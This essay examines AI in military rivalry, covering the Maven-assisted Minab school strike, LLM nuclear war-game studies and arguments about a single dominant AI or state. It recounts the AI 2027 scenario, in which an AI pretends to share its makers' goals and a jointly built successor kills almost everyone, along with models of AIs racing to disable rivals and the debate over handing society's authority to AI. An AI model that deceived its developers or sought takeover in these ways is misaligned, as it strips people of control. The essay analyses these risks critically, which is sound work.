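Maven seems to have saved a great deal of planning time. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing a list of targets and checking that each served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's internal review. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their account from Bloomberg.

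What the United States gained from the time saved is less clear. By July, Cooper had told his superiors that American forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This bears on the first premise of the argument from rivalry, because faster decisions strengthen a state only if slow decisions were holding it back. A country with overwhelming firepower may have lacked something else, such as a workable plan for ending the war.

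### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports go as high as 180. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the compound. A wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website.

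As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the strike. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), but AP (2026) found in July that there was still no final account. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

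Those officials described a series of avoidable lapses. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The order for a massive opening assault left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some CENTCOM staff also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence.

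Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the data in the system and for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The company also said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials had already blamed people who fed the system stale data. No report has established that AI chose the school by itself.

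These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Delegation could have contributed to the deaths even if the software worked as Palantir designed it, because staff may have skipped a check that they assumed it had done. In that case, staff relied on Maven to spot old records, although nobody seems to have decided that it should be responsible for that. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

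The need for speed doesn't fully explain the strike, because the school was a fixed target and the United States had years to compare old and new satellite images of the site. At one hour per target, 25 people could review 1,000 fixed targets in about a week, and doing this before the war would give the enemy no extra time to react.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy is more serious for targets that move or hide, and AI still needs to improve at identifying them. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told the paper that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

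We also can't infer from one terrible mistake how often such mistakes happen. If 1 per cent of the targets were wrong, American forces made about 10 mistaken strikes on the first day and 130 in the first 38 days. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, an armed force can't know whether AI has made its mistakes more or less common.

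### Whether rivals have to match it

States planning for a war with the United States will have noticed the figure of 1,000 targets in a day, but they can respond to fast targeting without handing more of their own decisions to AI. They can hide their launchers, move them more often or build decoys. They may also conclude from the months of fighting since then that a country can survive the first day.

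Russia had its own reasons to use AI in targeting before the war on Iran began. Chatham House reports that both sides in Ukraine use it to process data and select targets. Some scholars in China had also already warned that military AI could escalate a conflict, as Sam Bresnick reported in Lawfare in 2024. We can't tell from this whether Russia or China has delegated more decisions to AI because of Maven. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that the technology makes escalation and miscalculation more likely.

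The evidence that fear of a rival drives militaries to hand decisions to AI is better for the United States. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy to bring AI to about 3 million military and civilian staff. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the push for faster decisions partly to concern about falling behind China.

The same article describes how this haste nearly caused a clash with China. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command put information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely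 at the report and found the error.

The story rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also notes, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Still, the chatbot only gave advice, the lowest degree of delegation, and that was enough to send aircraft towards a Chinese ship. A late human check stopped the operation. That check would not have happened if the commanders had believed they had only ten minutes.

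### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out how AI would behave in a crisis by having language models play the leaders of rival states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work. It had five models run invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing each day among 27 actions that ranged from peaceful ones to a nuclear attack. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now nearly three years out of date.

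Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

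In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Share of its games in which the model reached at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

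Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. Threats also worked badly. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 18 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games with no deadline, and lost to both other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of those games. If this carries over to real advice, a model that officials found cautious when they tested it in calm conditions could give more aggressive advice in a crisis with an ultimatum about to expire.

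The games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and revealed the mistake only to the side responsible. These happened in 86 per cent of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. In one case, it had ordered what it described as a controlled strike, limited to military targets. Jacobs presents the accidents as the models going further than their own reasoning supported, but the program introduced them at random.

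In later work, models chose nuclear war much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They threatened to use them more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in how those countries plan to use their weapons.

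The number of decisions may partly explain the difference between the two results. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). A small risk per decision can therefore become a large one over a crisis, and faster systems make more decisions each day. The remaining gap, between 47 and 95 per cent, probably comes from the design of the games.

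Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An official who repeated the question could notice the inconsistency, but one in a hurry would ask once and see a single confident answer.

### Why the models escalate

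In Payne's games, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so making a concession normally meant losing territory. The prompts also encouraged aggression. One scenario included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's biography gave him a high tolerance for risk. A model that never concedes under these conditions may therefore just be following a good strategy for the game.

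But the rules don't explain everything. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for all 40 turns and neither used a nuclear weapon, even though one was slowly losing territory.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said the leadership expected to win, and launching always guaranteed a win. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the English prompt also told it to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs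 whatever the language.

A language model that referees a war game can also cause escalation. It decides what happens after each move, so it can turn an ambiguous manoeuvre into an attack. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this among five ways such games can fail, and argues that no armed force should base plans on them without auditable evidence that they are safe to use. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and say that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

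Simulated leaders also lose nothing when a city is destroyed. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack any equivalent. Zhao thinks there may be a more basic problem, that models may not understand stakes as people do. But human players in a war game don't face real losses either, so it is fairer to compare models with them than with real leaders. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players.

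An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that it found the models significantly more aggressive. Touchent quotes a milder sentence from the study, in which the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. The evidence that models escalate more than people would in the same position is therefore limited, and it comes from models that are now old.

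No government has proposed letting a language model launch nuclear weapons, and most nuclear powers have said that humans will make that decision. The games are more relevant to the advice that models give leaders. A leader who receives five options from a model that never suggests a concession may not think of one either.

### Whether AI could prevent a war begun by mistake

People make serious mistakes in crises even without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's records showed the airliner climbing, while the crew believed it was diving towards them. Software that compared what the crew said with what the radar recorded might have saved the aircraft.

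*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that models might have an advantage over people in a crisis because they can process far more data and do so without human emotion. Better forecasts could also help prevent war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win, and each has reason to hide its real strength. If AI gave both governments the same accurate estimate of who would win, the weaker one could settle without a war. This would work less well if much of a state's strength lay in software that its rival could not examine.

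The hope that AI will make judgement steadier has weaker support so far. A model that changes its advice when asked the same question again, or when given a deadline, is not obviously steadier than a frightened general. Newer models may do better. Human experts also disagree with each other, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study does not show whether experts would have been more consistent.

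Better information also does not remove the need for time. On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet satellites to report five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A better system might never have raised the alarm, which supports the case for AI, but in this case a person's doubt kept the mistake from going further.

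Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 30 years, and the chance of a real attack in those 30 years is 1 per cent. Even if the system would detect almost any real attack, only about one alarm in 110 would be genuine. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth of that rate, about one alarm in 12 would be genuine, and a government that fired as soon as an alarm sounded would still start a war by mistake eleven times out of twelve.

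Governments can use the time AI saves to check a decision or to act sooner. If AI prepares in ten minutes an analysis that used to take ten hours, a president with a day to decide has almost ten more hours to question it, call allies and hear from the other side. But fear of a faster rival pushes governments to act sooner. In February 2026, Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, yet officials told Bloomberg that American staff had less time to check each target.

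## Whether one system could come to dominate the rest

The last premise of the argument from rivalry is that one system comes to dominate the rest. The war on Iran showed how hard it can be to control even one country. A government that wanted to dominate the world would have to overcome states much stronger than Iran, several of which have nuclear weapons.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency would have at least two powers: preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. The United States has neither power over the world today. It can't stop China from building missiles or move the border between India and Pakistan.

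A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic whose citizens elected its leaders and disagreed about almost everything. It could even be something other than a state, such as a superintelligent machine that did so little that people hardly noticed it. The machine might leave every government in place and step in only when one of them started to build a dangerous weapon.

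A singleton also doesn't have to involve AI. Bostrom would even count a moral code, if everyone followed it and it directed their behaviour towards common ends. All these arrangements could solve problems that need the whole world to act together. The definition is so broad that two people who both expect a singleton may have very different futures in mind.

### The case that one will form

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, partly because political units have grown larger over time. People lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and many states now belong to regional alliances and international bodies.

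The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had around 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Such a long trend is a poor guide to the next century. At the same average rate, the number would halve every 260 years and take another 2,000 years to reach one. The number has also risen recently, with the United Nations growing from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because the European empires and the Soviet Union broke up. Milner and Solstad's measure of concentration, which would be 1 if one state held everything, has not gone above 0.42 since the early nineteenth century.

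A breakthrough in AI could cut the process short by giving somebody a decisive lead. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The United States didn't attack, and it lost its monopoly. In the early 1960s it considered crippling China's nuclear programme and again held back. A government with a lead in AI might also hesitate, though it could more easily justify a cyberattack that killed nobody than an atomic bombing.

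People might also choose a singleton to end arms races or solve other problems that separate states can't. Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could persuade them, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But the United Nations let its members keep their armies and gave five of them a veto. States have also solved some global problems without forming a singleton. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they used their own laws to phase out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

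New technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a central authority find its opponents, while cryptography would help those opponents hide. For Bostrom's three reasons, a singleton could emerge over a very long period, but only a decisive lead would be likely to produce one within decades.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

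Alexander Wendt had earlier argued that states created self-help and could replace it. His *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) reaches a bolder conclusion than Bostrom's. Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, although his argument does not depend on the date.

Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. States would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common authority's binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, and they would not need a world president. A completed European Union that covered the whole planet would meet this definition.

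Part of Wendt's argument resembles Dafoe's account of military competition. Wendt adds that war becomes more destructive as rivals copy each other's weapons, so states must be larger to protect their people. For example, town walls stopped being useful once besiegers had cannon, and national borders can't stop ballistic missiles.

Wendt concedes that this pressure isn't enough. Nuclear deterrence lets states live with the danger, because an attacker can't expect to survive. States may also prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all of them would be safer under a common authority, each may be afraid to submit before the others do. Wendt therefore adds a second force, the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to accept that they count, so that anyone who harms them owes them a reason. Wendt thinks an order that denies some members this acceptance will be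 unstable, and that the struggle for recognition will end only when one state recognises and protects everyone.

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon objects that this argument neglects human choice while also relying on it. In the original article, Wendt argues that people's choices affect how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it does. That is difficult to defend, because people who can delay a world state for a century might be able to delay it for another. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects to all theories in which history moves towards a fixed end, on the related ground that early decisions can rule out later ones. For example, the five countries that received a veto in 1945 can veto any proposal to abolish it.

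The desire for recognition can also break up states. Algerians, Bangladeshis and many others fought to leave larger states that had refused to treat them as equals. Wendt could reply that peoples must gain recognition separately before they can join as equals, but Britain already had full standing in the European Union when it left in 2020. Wendt identifies real pressures, but they don't make the outcome inevitable. A process that takes 100 to 200 years is also little help in judging what governments will do with AI in the next twenty.

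### One state wins outright

The most direct route is for one state to gain so large an advantage from AI that it can disable its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, have a simple model of such a contest, though the competitors in it are AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first powerful system prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, which prepares a defence once it has become powerful too. The first wins if

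attack time < lag + defence time

If the second system lags the leader by 60 days and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, the leader has 63 days to complete its attack and win. If the lag is only 15 days, the leader has 18 days, and an attack that takes 30 will fail. The time a system takes to become powerful does not affect this deadline because both systems have to go through it.

The gap of about six and a half months between the best American and Chinese AI systems would give the leader a long time to attack. But this conclusion comes from a model in which the second side can't prepare a defence until its own AI is ready. States can start preparing earlier, and some already have nuclear weapons.

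Whether attack is faster than defence may depend on how much each side spends. Suppose a power grid's software has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. If the defender fixes the flaw it found, the attack has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the defender finds and fixes 95 flaws while the attacker still finds only one, that chance rises to 95 in 100. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that attackers seem to have the advantage in cyberattacks when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it as both invest more.

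Even if a state won this way, its government might not hold final authority. Suppose the president wanted to lift a blockade, but the company that built the AI objected and the AI advised against it. The president is in charge if officials understand the system well enough to overrule it and can replace it. If the army and the tax office can't work without the company's updates, the company may hold final authority. If neither the government nor the company can tell whether the AI is following its instructions, the AI may hold it.

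Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that something like the second case is already developing. Governments increasingly see, classify and predict through systems that private companies have built, though the companies do not formally govern. The companies are still far from having control, since a government can pass laws, cancel contracts or take over a company. Those powers would be less useful if the government had nobody left who could run the system.

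### Rivals bargain and merge

Two rivals might also combine their systems to avoid a war. Suppose both want resources worth 100, the stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 40. On average, the stronger would get 42 from fighting and the weaker 18. If they split the resources 70 to 30 without fighting, both do better. States often fail to reach such bargains because each fears the other will break its word. AI systems might succeed by building a joint successor that each could inspect, and handing their power to it.

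*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how rivalry between the United States and China could lead to one dominant AI system. China steals an advanced model, the race speeds up, and OpenBrain, a fictional American company, becomes a corporation of AIs overseen by fewer and fewer human managers. The company's AI pretends to share its makers' goals. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty and design a common successor to enforce it. Both governments welcome the treaty, but the successor serves the AIs that designed it and eventually kills almost everyone.

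In this ending, the two states believe they have made a bargain, but final authority has passed to the AI. People could stay in charge under the same bargain if each government had experts who could check the joint system without relying on its own AI. That would be hard, because the bargain would be most attractive just when the systems had become too complicated for people to follow.

A scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. Rival states have merged peacefully before, as England and Scotland did in 1707 after centuries of war, but those two had shared a monarch for a hundred years. Two hostile governments would have to trust AI systems much more than they do today before letting them settle the terms.

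### Independent systems come to share values

Bostrom also allows that a singleton could arise from shared values, without anyone winning power or negotiating an agreement. If all advanced cultures, or all advanced AI systems, came to accept the same basic values, they might act as one agency while remaining separate. A moral code could spread if its followers treated each other better than they treated outsiders.

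Suppose 100 AI systems all deal with one another. Followers of a code give each other terms worth 3 units a year and everyone else terms worth 1, but following the code uses up 40 units. When 10 systems follow it, another system that joins gains only 20 units, less than the 40 it uses up. Once more than 20 follow it, joining is worthwhile, and the benefit grows with each new member.

No state, supplier or AI would hold final authority over such an order, so nobody could require a correction if the code turned out to be harmful. Once all 100 systems had joined, any system that left by itself would lose 158 units a year.

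Chinese and American models have given similar answers to surveys of moral values, but this is weak evidence that they would cooperate, because systems with similar values can still have conflicting goals. Immanuel Kant gave the example of King Francis I of France, who supposedly pledged to want whatever Emperor Charles V wanted, when both men wanted Milan. Similarly, two AI systems could each put their own country's safety first and go to war over it.

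### Coalitions, copying and nuclear weapons

States that fear domination often join forces against the strongest. European coalitions defeated Napoleon and, with American and Soviet help, Hitler. A coalition would have some leverage over the leading country in AI, because no country makes everything AI needs. The United States designs the best AI chips, for example, but relies heavily on Taiwan to make them and on the Netherlands for the machines that print their circuits.

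Coalitions can also fail. In the fourth century BC, Qin, one of seven large Chinese states, reorganised its government. It registered households for taxes and conscription, and awarded ranks for success in battle instead of leaving them to noble families. Its rivals formed several alliances, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals, and by 221 BC it had conquered all six. This may be the best historical case for the argument from rivalry, because much of Qin's advantage came from how it governed. But Qin completed its conquest about 135 years after the reforms began, and its dynasty collapsed within 15 years of that victory.

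Followers in AI copy much faster than Qin's rivals did, and so far they have stayed only months behind. Copying protects them less if each gain helps the leader grow faster, but it still forces any leader that wants to dominate to act quickly.

Nuclear weapons are probably the strongest obstacle to dominance. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads that can reach its rival, and the rival's AI helps to destroy 99 per cent of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 10 could still destroy 10 cities. To remove the threat, an attacker would have to find submarines at sea and launchers on the move, and shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI might eventually make all of this possible. An attacker would still have no safe way to test the plan, and a country that foresaw the danger could hide its weapons better, build more or prepare to fire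 sooner.

This protection covers only states with nuclear weapons and the allies they would defend. AI could give a state what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "subnuclear dominance", in which it subdues other countries without disturbing the nuclear balance. The result might be two or three powers that each dominate a region, which would be grim for their neighbours but would not be a singleton.

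### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might act before a rival's AI could threaten their missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

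A state that rushes to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and could dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one. Rivals could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt a model during training, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

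Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, but they don't expect it to stay stable on its own. They want governments to agree on which acts of sabotage are more serious, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a chatbot. AI inspectors might help by checking a project and reporting only whether it broke the rules.

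Countries planning to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance would find it hard to know when to act. They have to judge what the rival's computers may soon produce, whereas a country in a nuclear stand-off retaliates after an attack that everybody can see. Suppose three rivals, acting independently, each have an even chance of detecting and stopping a real bid for dominance. Together they would stop it 87.5 per cent of the time. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance a year of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one, there is about a 14 per cent chance each year that at least one of them attacks an ordinary project. Inspections would reduce these mistakes, but the rivals most worried about each other would be the least willing to let inspectors in.

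Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a template, destroyed perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on to enrich more uranium than before. An AI company can restore a damaged model from a copy. A counterargument is that attacks can deter a government without each causing lasting damage, as long as the government expects more of them. This argument is more convincing for a huge project that takes years than for one that is a few weeks from success, when a rival would be most desperate to stop it.

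The threat of sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. A government might treat a missile strike on its best data centre much like an attack on its army. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states would try quiet cyberattacks first, and that leaving a rival free to seek dominance is also dangerous. Both points seem right, but they make the threat of sabotage a reason for governments to negotiate rather than something to depend on for decades. Sabotage also offers no protection against a state that pulls ahead gradually by using ordinary AI well in its ministries and factories, because there would be no single project to attack.

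### Whether dominance would slow itself down

As one state pulls ahead, the rivalry that the argument depends on may weaken. If Milner and Solstad's finding about concentrated power applies to AI, states far behind would feel less pressure to hand over decisions. A leader with no close rival would also have less reason to hurry and could restore checks it had dropped during the race.

If followers stopped copying the leader, the arms race might end well before it produced a singleton, but the leader could also benefit, because copying is one of the main obstacles to dominance. Much depends on why the leader was delegating decisions to AI. If it did so mainly out of fear, it would slow down once it felt safe. If it wanted cheaper administration or tighter control over its citizens, it would have no reason to stop.

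### One system or many

The main attraction of a singleton is that it could end arms races. A government under one would never have to hand its air defences to AI just because a neighbour had done so. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, much of it in response to each other's spending. Bostrom adds that a singleton could prevent a destructive race to colonise space and stop one group from using a new technology to seize most of the world's resources.

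The drawback is that nobody outside a singleton could correct it if it went wrong. A badly governed state today may lose people, trade or wars to better-governed ones, and its citizens can see how others live. East Germans could watch West German television, and many of them escaped to the West when they got the chance. People under a bad singleton would have no other society to observe or escape to. Bostrom thinks that such a singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. A well-designed singleton could preserve different societies within it as a source of ideas, but its subjects would have to rely on it to do so.

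Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligent systems. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people may keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

The benefit of having many systems depends on their being independent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent systems does. If companies train all 20 in the same way, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Studies of shared errors among today's models suggest that the true figure could be closer to 10 per cent, though they measured mistakes and not goals. One friendly system out of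 20 may also be of little help if the other 19 can attack faster than it can defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that their preference for several systems over one depends on such wars being rare.

Having many systems gives people more chances to learn. If the first powerful system turns out to have a dangerous flaw, other systems can help contain it, and developers can avoid the flaw in the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, argues for going much further, with billions of AIs working for the world's eight billion people instead of one or two that run everything. This would spread power more widely, as long as a few companies didn't control all the AIs.

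But people could lose control without any single system taking over. Dean Ball, in an OpenAI essay that gives only his own views, *The Silent Consensus*, imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and makes products better than any rival that still uses people. Managers who slow it down have good reason to step back, and competition pushes managers at other companies to step back too. If that happens throughout the economy, people may no longer direct it, even while thousands of companies and AI systems still compete. The same could happen among competing states.

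### The dispute of November 2026

Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will take over the direction of society. He told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

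The following month, the leaders of the main AI companies argued about it in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and say that if AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, it may be wrong to keep people in charge.

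Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written three days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

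Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have long claimed that it makes faster and better decisions, and said that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products.

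Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should govern, so the positions are closer than the argument made them sound. Inside a government, it is harder to separate governing from completing a task. If a system decides every benefit claim in a country and nobody reviews its reasons, it is doing much of the governing, even though deciding a single claim is a task.

Rivalry could also lead states to give AI more decisions than they otherwise would. Amodei firmly rejects government by AI, but Mills reports that he told CBS in February that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman has also said companies must take competitive pressure into account to prevent an accidental or deliberate transfer of control.

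In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence, and that the only good alternative he knows of is not to build it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has at least outlined an approach, in which trustworthy AIs stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and help contain them, but he doesn't think the companies are on course to achieve this.

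Amodei has suggested that several elected governments might jointly oversee powerful AI, because he fears that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether they want such AI at all. Joint oversight could also lead to a singleton. If those governments controlled the most powerful AI and could stop everyone else from building a rival, they would together have the first of Bostrom's two powers, and China would have good reason to resist them.

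## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

China would probably resist a group of foreign governments that controlled the most powerful AI, but it might accept limits that applied to both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both states end up handing decisions to AI. But governments deal with each other for decades, so a state that cheats this year has to expect a response next year.

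### How repeated dealings change the game

In a repeated version with the same payoffs, the states choose again every year. A state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it delegates alone, 1 if both delegate and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose each state holds back until it sees the other delegate, and then delegates for good. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, a gain of 1. If its rival notices after a year, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss of 2 each time.

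Whether cheating pays depends on how much a state cares about later years. Call the weight it gives next year's payoff δ. If δ is 0.5, a payoff of 2 next year counts as 1 today, and the same payoff a year later counts as 0.5. Holding back for good is then worth 3/(1 − δ). If the rival takes *k* years to notice, cheating is worth (4 − 3δ<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

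δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/3

| Years before the rival notices | Lowest weight at which holding back can last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

The weight a government gives next year depends on its patience and on how likely the contest is to continue. If it thinks there is a one in four chance each year that somebody will gain a decisive lead and end the contest, that weight can't be above 0.75. At 0.75, cheating benefits the government only if the rival would take at least four years to notice. A belief that AI will soon settle the contest therefore makes agreement harder, even if the belief is wrong.

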